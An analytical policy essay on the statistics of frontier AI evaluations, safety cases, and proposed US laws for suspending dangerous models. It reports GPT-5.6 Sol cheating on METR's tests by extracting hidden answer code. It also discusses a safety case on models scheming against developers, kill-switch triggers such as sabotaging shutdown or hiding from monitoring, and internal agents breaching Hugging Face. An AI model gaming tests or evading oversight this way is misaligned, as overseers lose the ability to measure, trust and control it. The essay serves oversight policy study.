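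The newer version of Mythos Preview completed The Last Ones in six of ten attempts, and the earlier version in three of ten. Ten attempts each are too few to be sure that the newer version is better. The 95% confidence interval, a range calculated by a method that captures the true success rate at least 95% of the time, is about 7% to 65% for the earlier version and 26% to 88% for the newer one. If the two versions were equally good, a gap this large would appear by chance about 37% of the time.

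Suppose a law barred the release of any model that could complete the simulation more than half the time. Both intervals include 50%, so neither result would show, at that level of confidence, whether the model was over the limit. If the later version kept succeeding 60% of the time, AISI would need about 110 attempts to show that the model's true rate was above 50%.

A court might not require that much certainty. In most civil cases, the side making a claim only has to show that the claim is more likely true than not. If a judge starts with no view about the success rate, six successes in ten make it about 73% likely that the true rate is above one half, while three in ten make it about 11% likely. The judge could reasonably find that the later version had a true rate above one half, even though a scientist would call the question open. A law with a pass mark should therefore state how certain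 the regulator has to be.

A 50% pass mark would be a poor measure of danger because an attacker can try again. A model that succeeds in 30% of independent attempts has an 83% chance of succeeding at least once in five tries.

### How many clean runs show that a failure is rare?

A test of safeguards has to show that something almost never happens. If a model does something dangerous in a fraction *p* of its runs, the chance of *n* clean runs in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. That chance is 5% when *p* is roughly 3/*n*, so after *n* clean runs testers can rule out only failure rates above that level with 95% confidence.

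After 300 clean runs, the true failure rate could still be 1%. To show that the rate is below 1 in 1,000, testers need about 3,000 clean runs, or about 4,700 runs if one of them goes wrong. Even 1 in 1,000 may be too high for a popular product, because if customers ran the model a million times a day, it would fail about a thousand times.

The calculation assumes that the runs are independent and resemble real use. AISI's test of GPT-6 Astra ran 100 scenarios five times each, which reveals less than running 500 different scenarios once. Attackers also don't choose their requests at random. Someone who finds a trick that reliably defeats a safeguard can use it every time, however low the average failure rate was in testing.

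Large samples are practical when each test is a short question. China's content test uses samples of 1,000 questions, enough to measure a 90% pass rate to within about two percentage points. But 3,000 attempts at a simulated network attack could use 300 billion tokens under AISI's token limit, and a tester would have to repeat them for each new version of the model.

### When the scoring rule decides the result

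In June 2026, METR tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A time horizon is the length of task, in the time a skilled person would need, that a model completes half the time. But the model often cheated, for example by extracting hidden source code that contained details of the expected answer. METR (2026) published three estimates that differed only in how it counted the cheating:

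| How METR counted cheating | Time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| As a failure (its standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left those attempts out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As a success | Over 270 hours | None given; beyond what the tasks can reliably measure |

The lowest figure puts the model roughly level with Anthropic's older Claude Opus 4.6, while the highest is nearly seven working weeks, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*. METR considered none of the three figures robust. If a law imposed extra duties at 24 hours, they would not apply to GPT-5.6 Sol under METR's standard method but would apply under the other two.

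Counting cheating as failure makes sense when the aim is to measure how much honest work a model can do. In a test of danger, it lowers the score of a model that is good at getting round restrictions, which is one of the abilities a regulator would worry about. Regulators should set the scoring rule before the test, or a developer and its critics will each choose the rule they prefer.

METR nevertheless concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol did not meet OpenAI's Critical threshold for AI self-improvement, based on the long-term trend in AI capabilities and on other scores OpenAI had shared. This was a sensible use of expert judgement, but it relied partly on the developer's own figures. METR warned readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight, because OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions that depended on non-public information.

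A test can also be too easy to locate a threshold. AISI also measures time horizons for cyberattacks, but only six of its tasks would take an expert eight hours or more. The newer Mythos Preview completed all six every time, even with a limit of 2.5 million tokens per task. The result shows that the model can do these tasks, but not how much harder a task must be for the model to fail.

### The biology trial

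A model that answers difficult questions about viruses won't necessarily help a beginner make one. The best way to find out is to give some beginners access to AI, give others only the internet, and compare them in a laboratory. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of this kind. The trial randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to use either AI or only the internet. They spent up to eight weeks on tasks that model the steps for producing a virus from its genetic sequence. The AI group used leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI with their safety classifiers switched off.

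Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). So few people succeeded in either group that the result is compatible with AI cutting the success rate by three quarters or more than doubling it. Hong and colleagues had expected about 19% of the group without AI to succeed. At the actual rate, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

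The trial showed signs of a modest benefit from AI. For 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked, more of the AI group got that far. In an analysis added after the trial, the researchers pooled the tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, though the true effect could have been anywhere from slightly negative to 2.6 times as likely.

The trial is good evidence that high scores on written biology tests can overstate how much a model helps in a laboratory, which is a reason for caution about declaring any model, including a newer one, dangerous on such scores alone. But the trial can't show how much newer models help, because it ended in August 2025 and both the models and people's skill at using them have changed since. Hong and colleagues also caution against using their results to estimate the worst case. Neither a developer nor a regulator could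 cite the trial as proof that a 2026 model is safe or dangerous.

### Whose threshold?

Even a precise result has no legal effect until somebody compares it with a threshold, and the existing thresholds measure different things. Courts can easily apply the computing thresholds in the EU, South Korea and the three American states, because the developer can calculate the figure before anybody runs a test. But the thresholds differ, so a model trained with 5 × 10²⁵ operations is above the EU's and below California's. Because computing is only a rough proxy for danger, it is a reasonable way to decide which developers have to run tests but a poor reason to take a model off the market.

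OpenAI's policy chief wrote in September that the company wants regulation based on capabilities instead (Lehane, 2026, *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*). Developers already use capability levels, but the levels differ between companies. OpenAI's framework has a formal threshold for cyberattacks, while Anthropic's 2025 policy set formal thresholds for weapons and AI research but listed cyberattacks only as a subject for further study.

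Anthropic and OpenAI had similar lower thresholds for biological weapons, both concerning help for people with basic technical training. Their higher thresholds differed, so a court couldn't treat them as equivalent. Anthropic asked whether a model could substantially help a moderately resourced state weapons programme, while OpenAI asked whether it could help an expert create a dangerous new kind of threat. The NSA's classified cyber tests could measure both companies' models on one scale, but outsiders can't see the results.

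In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed perplexity as a common measure. It is based on how well a model predicts the next token in a text. A perplexity of ten means that the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing between ten equally likely tokens, so a lower number means better prediction. Developers would agree not to go below a certain perplexity until they were better at understanding and monitoring their models. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published eight days later, proposes using perplexity alongside other evaluations.

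Perplexity is a single number that testers can calculate from a large amount of text, which avoids the problem of small samples. But it measures general ability, not danger. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), citing TechCrunch, reports that Pachocki acknowledged that scores are hard to compare between companies and don't capture improvements from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. Two models could therefore have the same perplexity and very different hacking skills. OpenAI calculated its published scores with internal code, so outsiders can't check them.

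The proposal also doesn't specify what progress in monitoring would be enough or who would verify it, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026). Google, OpenAI and Anthropic intend to set up a Standards Authority for Frontier AI by early 2027, according to thezvi's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*. That body might settle some of these questions.

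### Making the developer prove safety

If tests can't settle whether a model is dangerous, the outcome depends on who bears the burden of proof. When a regulator must prove danger, missing evidence helps the developer. A law could reverse this by requiring the developer to submit a safety case, which is a structured, evidence-based argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. The developer divides its main claim into smaller ones, supports each of them, and answers objections that could undermine the argument. If it had only ten clean test runs to offer, the lack of evidence would then count against it, because its claim would be largely unproven.

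According to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026), Britain's nuclear industry formally adopted safety cases in 1965, and other dangerous industries followed. On 28 September 2026, OpenAI wrote in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that "structured safety documentation should be required" before a developer continues any frontier reinforcement learning run. It called full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledged that they would be hard to make as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power.

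Under OpenAI's guidelines, the team that wants to train a model explains how it will keep the model behaving as intended, contain it and monitor it. *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a report by 卜 published on a Chinese financial news site, describes how this argument is reviewed. Someone from another team looks for weaknesses in it and writes a dissent, and the training team has to respond. Senior leaders, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, then review the argument, and any one of them can veto the run. Auditors should have enough access to check the argument. A new problem that might invalidate it, such as a security flaw, should trigger a plan to pause the affected runs.

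The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* noted that the guidelines covered only reinforcement learning, not the use of a finished model inside or outside the company. By November, OpenAI had introduced safety cases and required a safety review before a model could move from research to internal use, and from there to customers. But everyone with a veto works for OpenAI, and the burden of proof shifts in law only if somebody outside the company can reject the safety case.

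One objection to safety cases is that they can become paperwork that justifies a decision the company has already made, which engineers call "paper safety". Feakins and colleagues argue that many proposed safety cases for AI start too late, because they rest on testers finding nothing wrong with a finished model. For an aircraft engine, testing is only part of the argument, which also covers how engineers reduced the dangers throughout its design. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, thinks developers should concentrate on collecting evidence instead of writing safety cases, because the format could distort their thinking. Feakins and colleagues reply that a proper safety case is a way to collect evidence about risks throughout development.

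Early examples show how hard it is to write a convincing safety case. Google DeepMind wrote one arguing that its models were unable to scheme, meaning to pursue hidden goals against their developers' wishes. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) found that the safety case didn't analyse how much confidence each claim needed. DeepMind had acknowledged important objections but thought its argument would hold in the near future. The reviewers wrote that nobody can accept the remaining risk while such objections are unresolved.

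*Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) builds on DeepMind's case and relies more on safeguards than on the model's inability to cause harm. Its target is a risk of 1 in 10,000, but it lists as a weakness in its argument that it neither derives this number nor states how confident anyone should be in it. If the target means one failure in 10,000 runs, supporting it by testing alone would take about 30,000 runs without a failure.

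These gaps would matter less if a regulator could send back a weak safety case. But its staff would still have to understand the argument well enough to find what the developer left out.

### Acting on uncertain tests

Other fields attach legal consequences to imperfect tests by allowing for error. British police guidance generally suggests penalising drivers only when they exceed the speed limit by at least 10% plus 2 miles per hour. In England, drink-driving law calls for two breath samples and uses the lower reading. Aviation regulators grounded the Boeing 737 MAX within days of its second crash, before investigators had established the cause.

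AI regulators could use the same methods. They could build in a margin by requiring stronger safeguards before tests show that a model has reached the dangerous level. OpenAI did something similar in December 2025, when it began planning as though each new model could pose a "high" risk, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI: Planning as Though New AI Models Can Pose ‘High’ Risk* (2025). After an unclear result, such as three successes in ten runs, a regulator could order more runs, preferably by a second tester using different scenarios.

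A temporary measure can limit the danger while testers gather evidence. In August 2026, OpenAI kept its largest planned training run on hold and used smaller runs to study the model's behaviour and check its safeguards (Help Net Security, *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks*, 2026). A regulator could justify a temporary hold with weaker evidence than a permanent ban would need, because a mistaken hold would delay the product by weeks rather than end it.

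Police can estimate a speed camera's error by testing it against a car whose speed they know. Testers can do something similar for hacking by comparing a model's results in simulations with its results against real, well-defended software. But they can't check a biological weapons test against real attacks, so a regulator would have to choose the margin of error by judgement and be ready to defend it in court.

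## What should follow a failed evaluation?

A failed evaluation can lead to anything from a published report to a prison sentence. A dangerous model may have to be restricted even if nobody did anything wrong. A developer may also deserve a fine for skipping a required test or lying about the result, even if its model is harmless.

Measures that do more damage when they are mistaken should require more evidence and offer a better appeal:

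| Consequence | Evidence it should require | Speed | Appeal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publishing the result | The result itself | Days or weeks | A request to redact secrets |
| Stronger safeguards and a retest | A credible failure of a safeguard | Weeks | A second tester, or a different fix |
| Restricting who can use the model | A dangerous ability and doubts about the safeguards | Days | Quick review by the agency |
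| Delaying release | The same, or too little evidence of safety | Before release | Quick review and a fixed end date |
| Suspending a model already in use | A serious danger that could cause harm soon | Hours or days | A hearing within weeks, then a court |
| Recalling a model for good | Proof that no available safeguard is adequate | Months | Full court review first |
| Fining the company | Proof that it broke a rule | Months | A court |
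| Prison | Proof beyond reasonable doubt that a person knowingly broke the law | Years | A criminal trial and appeal |

Suspension is the hardest response to design because officials may have to act before the evidence is complete, and a mistake can do serious damage. The main American proposals of 2026 differ most in how they handle suspension.

### Anthropic's draft bill

In October 2026, Politico reported that Anthropic had been showing members of Congress a draft bill on frontier AI. According to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*, it would work like this:

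1. Independent evaluators register with the Commerce Department. Developers can pay them, as long as the payment doesn't depend on the findings.
2. The evaluators periodically assess each developer and its frontier models.
3. Evaluators who find an "imminent enumerated risk" report it to Commerce within 72 hours of completing the assessment.
4. If Commerce agrees that the model is dangerous, it can ask a judge at the federal district court in Washington to suspend it.

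The model has to pose a foreseeable and imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in damage. The risk must come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's controls.

California's SB 53 uses the same figures only to define the risks that developers must plan for. A judge asked to stop a model would need evidence that a disaster was close. Current tests can show that a model is able to attack a network, but rarely that a disaster is close. Even after the breach at Hugging Face, Commerce might have struggled to get an order, because nobody was injured.

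The reporting deadline could also allow long delays. If the 72 hours start only when the assessment is complete, an evaluator who finds a danger in the first week of a three-month assessment might not have to report it until the end.

In June, Anthropic (2026) had published a longer list of options in its Advanced AI Framework. Under one of them, an agency could act if a developer had not published a required report, or if the evaluator was unqualified, had a conflict of interest, or got too little time or access. It could also act if an assessment found a significant risk of catastrophe. The agency could then seek fines, a ban on releasing further models until the developer fixed the problem or, in extreme cases, limits on models already in use. Most of these grounds would be much easier to prove than a risk of catastrophe, because a judge can check whether a report exists, for example,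 without having to estimate that risk.

An Anthropic spokesperson said the draft represents the framework's proposals, according to The Business Times' *Anthropic pitches AI safety bill to lawmakers*. But news reports on the draft mention only imminent danger as a reason to stop a model.

Anthropic also wrote in June that Congress shouldn't override state laws unless the federal rules were at least as strong as the toughest measures in Anthropic's framework. The company's draft bill would override state rules on risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reporting, according to Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill to limit how Washington halts dangerous AI*. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, called the draft "pretty reasonable" but weaker than a rival bill, the FRONTIER Act.

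### The FRONTIER Act

Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the *FRONTIER Act* (2026) in the U.S. House in July. The bill would require the largest developers to hire an evaluator licensed by the Commerce Department. The requirement applies to companies with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years. The evaluator would judge whether the developer has reduced the risk of catastrophe enough for the model's benefits to outweigh it.

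If the evaluator recommends changes, the developer has 14 days to explain what it will do. The evaluator then has seven more days to judge whether that is enough, after which the developer reports to a new Commerce official, the under secretary for AI security. An evaluator that finds an imminent catastrophic risk must tell the commerce secretary as soon as practicable and within 72 hours.

The secretary can then suspend or restrict the model without asking a judge. The secretary first issues a provisional order, which lasts up to 45 days. The secretary normally has to warn the developer and give it a chance to fix the problem, but can skip this if the danger is too imminent. The developer has ten days to request a hearing, and the secretary must rule within 30 days of the request. A final order must include written reasons and lasts 90 days, and the secretary must make a new finding to renew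 it. Each order must state the conditions for lifting it. Disobeying an order can cost $10 million a day, and anyone who wilfully disobeys can go to prison for up to ten years.

The secretary's power may be broader than the word "imminent" suggests. The bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as a "present or impending catastrophic risk", and a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" of harm on the same scale as in Anthropic's draft. A secretary could therefore argue that a material risk that exists today is enough to use the power, even if the disaster itself is remote.

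Fathom (2026), a non-profit that promotes independent evaluation, welcomed the bill but wanted the government to have more ways to make companies fix problems before a catastrophe is imminent. The criticism is good because most failed evaluations call for a repair and a retest rather than an emergency order.

### Kill switches, compulsory tests and bans

Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act in the House two days after OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face breach. The bill would require companies to keep the ability to restrict or shut down their most powerful systems, and the Department of Homeland Security could order them to use it. A company that defied an emergency order could be fined $20 million a day, according to Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* (2026).

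Anadolu Agency's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act* lists the events that would allow an order, including a model sabotaging a shutdown instruction, hiding its actions from monitoring, or causing at least ten deaths or $100 million in damage through unintended conduct. Orders have to be proportionate, so the department might first tell a company to disable a single capability. These triggers are more concrete than a forecast of catastrophe, but officials would usually have to wait for something to go wrong.

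The bill probably wouldn't have covered the breach that prompted it, which began during a test and involved an unreleased model. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that the bill excludes incidents during structured testing and applies only to systems that companies offer to outsiders.

Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced an older bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, in September 2025. It would create a testing programme at the Department of Energy and require developers of the most advanced models to take part. A developer that refused couldn't lawfully release its model and would face a fine of at least $1 million a day. This ban wouldn't apply to models that did badly on the tests. The department would use the results to propose permanent rules to Congress.

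Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced plans in September 2026 to ban "superintelligence" permanently. Their definition includes systems that "match or exceed human cognitive performance and capabilities", according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). *Anthropic's proposed AI safety bill*, from Tom's Hardware, reports that Sanders has proposed a 20-year prison term for anyone who develops such a system. A criminal law has to make clear in advance what it prohibits. No agreed test shows when a model has matched human cognition, so a prosecutor could argue that a model already on sale had done so.

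OpenAI has also called for binding national rules. In June it published a blueprint for a federal framework, which *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026) examines provision by provision. Altman and Brockman's November proposal for shared capability limits would put the burden of proof on developers, whereas Anthropic's draft would require the Commerce Department to convince a judge that a model was dangerous.

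| Proposal | What could stop a model | Who decides | Training and internal use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's draft | Imminent danger of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage | A federal judge, at Commerce's request | Unclear |
| FRONTIER Act | A "present or impending" risk on the same scale | The commerce secretary, with court review later | Covered |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Loss of control, or serious harm from unintended conduct | The homeland security secretary | Mostly not covered |
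| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act | The developer's refusal to take part in government tests | The ban applies automatically | Ban covers release only |
| Sanders-Casar plan | Reaching superintelligence | Congress, through a permanent ban | Development covered |

### What could Congress pass?

Congress had passed none of these bills by late November 2026. Its term ends on 3 January 2027, and any bill it hasn't passed by then lapses. According to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026), Obernolte had hoped for a November hearing on the FRONTIER Act and possibly a full House vote in December. Lieu also wanted his bill passed before the term ended, but it was still in committee on 26 November.

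The fate of state laws is a major obstacle. Rep. Lori Trahan's office's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) says the FRONTIER Act's clause on state rules targets the frontier laws in California, New York and Illinois. In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) called the bill's predecessor the best federal framework for frontier AI safety yet proposed, but judged that it would do more harm than good because it would override so many state laws. On 19 November, Trahan released a new summary of a version that would let states keep stricter laws. Broadband Breakfast reported that she still hadn't released matching bill text a week later.

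Senators John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar were also close to proposing a bill until disagreements with Anthropic put it on hold. Newsquawk, a financial news service, relayed this from a Punchbowl report, so the details are uncertain. The dispute was reportedly over whether the Commerce Department should have a continuing power to seek court orders against developers.

Democrats will control the House from January. They won at least 250 of its 435 seats and 56 of the 100 Senate seats, according to 80,000 Hours, a group that gives career advice on global problems and favours stronger AI rules. If every Democrat supported a bill, it would still need four Republican senators to overcome a filibuster. Overriding a veto by President Trump would take 11 Republican senators and 40 Republicans in the House.

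Congress could do some things without winning that fight. 80,000 Hours suggests adding funding for CAISI, the federal testing institute, to a bill the president can't easily veto, such as the annual defence bill. Committees could also question developers' staff under oath at hearings, including about unpublished test results.

### The case for a power to block

Developers judge their own models, and a developer that waits risks losing ground to competitors. OpenAI still held back GPT-6.1 Astra, but Anthropic dropped its promise to pause, partly because rivals might not pause too. If a government could stop any developer, a careful company would lose less ground by waiting.

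Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei argued in June that the government should be legally able to block or deter dangerous releases, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). Two days later, the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to take two models offline.

That episode provides another argument for legislation. The government has already shown that it can stop a model without a law written for the purpose, so if such a law were rejected, developers would still face interference and officials would have to improvise it. Duncan (2026) reported in The Washington Post that a bipartisan group of House members had asked the administration to explain the order and say whether other companies should expect the same treatment.

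### Would a law restrain the executive?

The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, objects to officials' existing power to call a model dangerous without meeting fixed criteria or publishing their reasons. It argues that this leaves a company no way to challenge the decision in court. A president could use the same power to punish a company for being "too woke" or for failing to cooperate.

This is a strong objection to the current system, but it supports a well-drafted law as much as it supports having no power to block. The FRONTIER Act would address part of the objection. The secretary would have to give reasons, show the developer the evidence and prove the case at a hearing. Final orders would be public, apart from redactions, and a court could overturn any that were arbitrary or unlawful.

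The protection is much weaker in the first few weeks. Until the secretary issued a final order, courts could review a provisional one only on a claim that the law or the secretary's authority under it was unconstitutional. The June suspension of Fable 5 lasted 18 days, so a secretary could impose a similar one under a 45-day provisional order without a judge ever examining the evidence. Commerce itself would run the hearing on the order, and the bill doesn't require it to publish provisional orders.

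The bill also prohibits federal officials from using any other law to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. That should discourage another improvised export control. But officials could claim a different reason, such as keeping a technology from foreign armies, and argue that the prohibition didn't apply.

Anthropic's draft would restrain officials more by requiring a judge's approval before they act. It would also make it much harder for Commerce to repeat what it did to Anthropic in June. Anthropic therefore has an obvious interest in the clause, but it would protect other developers equally.

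### Free speech

Cato also argues that people develop and use AI to express themselves, which the First Amendment protects. Anthropic made a First Amendment claim against the Pentagon earlier in 2026, when it challenged its designation as a supply-chain risk (Tech Policy Press' *Trump's Anthropic Ban Is Lawless. Congress Must Respond With a Law*).

Courts are generally more willing to accept limits on dangerous conduct than on opinions. A law that covers only mass casualties and massive damage would therefore be easier to defend than a general power over "unsafe" models, which officials could use against a chatbot because of its political views. Anthropic's framework would also bar the government from treating developers differently for reasons unrelated to their models' risks or evaluation records.

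Even a duty to publish test results could face a legal challenge, because it compels a company to speak. *The Best AI Bill Congress Hasn't Introduced Yet* warns that a court could strike down the disclosure duties in the FRONTIER Act's predecessor but leave its ban on state laws in force. Developers would then face neither federal nor state disclosure rules. Congress could prevent this with a clause voiding both parts if a court strikes down either, but the sponsors' summary of the FRONTIER Act mentions no such clause.

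### Delay, capture and China

Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, told Reason that companies might do just enough to satisfy the government and stop competing on safety. Reason also says that years of approvals and paperwork held back America's commercial drone industry. That comparison is a good argument against requiring a licence for every release, which neither the FRONTIER Act nor the Kill Switch Act does. Thierer's worry is more plausible. The FRONTIER Act partly addresses it by letting Commerce revoke an evaluator's licence if the models it approved turn out to be inadequately protected, which gives evaluators a reason to demand more than the minimum.

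David Sacks criticized Amodei's plan as regulatory capture. That charge is weaker against the FRONTIER Act's evaluation duties, because only the largest developers would bear them. Those developers could still gain by shaping the rules or choosing lenient evaluators. Lorica (2026), in *Previewing the Debate Over Frontier AI Regulation*, compares private evaluators with the credit-rating agencies that took payment from the banks selling mortgage securities and gave top grades to bad ones before the financial crisis. Anthropic's draft would still let developers pay their evaluators.

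How much a suspension would help Chinese competitors depends on how long it lasts. A provisional order and one final order under the FRONTIER Act could together last 135 days, about four and a half months. That might use up much of one company's lead over Chinese open models, which is four to seven months on AISI's cyber tests. A two-week suspension would use up far less of it, and other American developers could keep working in either case. The risk to American competitiveness is therefore a good reason to keep orders short and make officials justify renewing them, but a weak reason to deny officials the power to suspend at all.

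### Who should decide?

The FRONTIER Act leaves the final decision to the commerce secretary, a politician whom the president can dismiss. The secretary must consult the under secretary for AI security but doesn't need that official's agreement. An expert regulator would understand the evidence better and have less reason to favour a political ally. It would need staff who can interpret difficult tests, and the EU's AI Office has struggled to hire such people.

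A judge is more independent but usually knows less about AI. Courts can act quickly, because a federal judge can issue a temporary restraining order within hours, if necessary before hearing the other side, and the order normally lasts up to 14 days. The greater difficulty is that Commerce would have to assemble persuasive evidence in that time.

Anthropic's June framework includes a sensible compromise for emergencies. The agency could act at once, but its order would lapse after a set period unless a court upheld it. If Congress set that period at a few days, officials could respond to a real emergency, and a company facing a baseless order would soon get a hearing before an independent judge.

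An international body would be better placed to treat developers from different countries equally. But no such body has the power to stop a model, and even the September call for control of frontier AI did not propose one with that power.

### Stopping a model before release

A power that applies only to a model's release would not have covered several of the incidents of 2026. The agents that broke into Hugging Face and Australia's Medicare portal were running inside OpenAI, and the model that reached a public chatbot in September was still in training.

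Under the FRONTIER Act, the secretary could suspend a model's "development, deployment, or internal use", or allow it to continue only with certain safeguards. A company that has to stop a training run loses time but little of its work, because developers regularly save copies of a model during training and can resume from one of them.

Anthropic's draft is less clear. News reports describe a power to block a model's release or use, but say that other agencies couldn't suspend its development or internal use. If the judge's power doesn't extend to training, no federal official could stop a dangerous training run. Amodei has since gone further than the reported draft, suggesting that the government should be able to block training.

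Officials also need to find out about problems inside a company. The FRONTIER Act would make developers report any "loss of control" of a frontier model. It would probably have covered the Hugging Face breach, although the bill doesn't define the phrase. Anthropic's June framework requires a report on loss of control only if somebody dies or is injured, so it would not have covered the breach.

Lorica is generally sceptical of new regulation but supports security requirements for training, monitoring for unauthorised activity by agents, and reports of serious incidents involving internal models. He also sees merit in requiring developers to evaluate a model before they use it to build its successor, but asks who would set the criteria. He is less convinced by proposals to make developers offer a model to the public for three to nine months before using it for their own research. Ordinary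 use might never reveal what the model would do with access to a company's research tools, and customers would face its other dangers first.

### Published weights and foreign models

No government can recall a model once people have downloaded its weights. The FRONTIER Act would extend a suspension to modified versions of the model, but it would bind only the developer, companies connected to it, and people who knowingly act in concert with them. It would not affect an unconnected person running a copy at home. The government could ask websites to remove the files, which would slow their spread but not stop it.

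The decision therefore has to come before the weights are published, and it should require more evidence of safety than a decision to sell access to the model on the developer's own servers. Evaluators should test the model without its safeguards, because users can remove them. A developer could also offer the model through its own servers for several months first, while it can still turn the model off. The FRONTIER Act similarly treats the release of weights as a major change that may call for a new risk assessment.

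The act would also cover a foreign developer that offers its model to Americans, if the model used enough computing. But a fine has little effect on a company with no staff or assets in the United States. Officials would have more influence over the American companies such a developer relies on, such as cloud providers. An order might bind a provider that knew about it and kept hosting the model for the developer.

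Existing rules also let the Commerce Department restrict technology from foreign adversaries. In 2024 it used them to ban US sales of antivirus software by the Russian company Kaspersky, and it could try to ban a Chinese AI model the same way. The FRONTIER Act might make this harder, because it bars using other laws against imminent catastrophic risks and states no exception for foreign developers. Officials would probably have to cite a different danger, such as spying.

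None of these measures would stop someone abroad from using a foreign model to attack American computers. Government institutes can at least test models with published weights and warn likely targets. The second half of Anthropic's framework recommends stronger defences for essential infrastructure, better monitoring for disease outbreaks and stockpiles of medical supplies. These would help no matter which country a dangerous model came from, but they take years to build.
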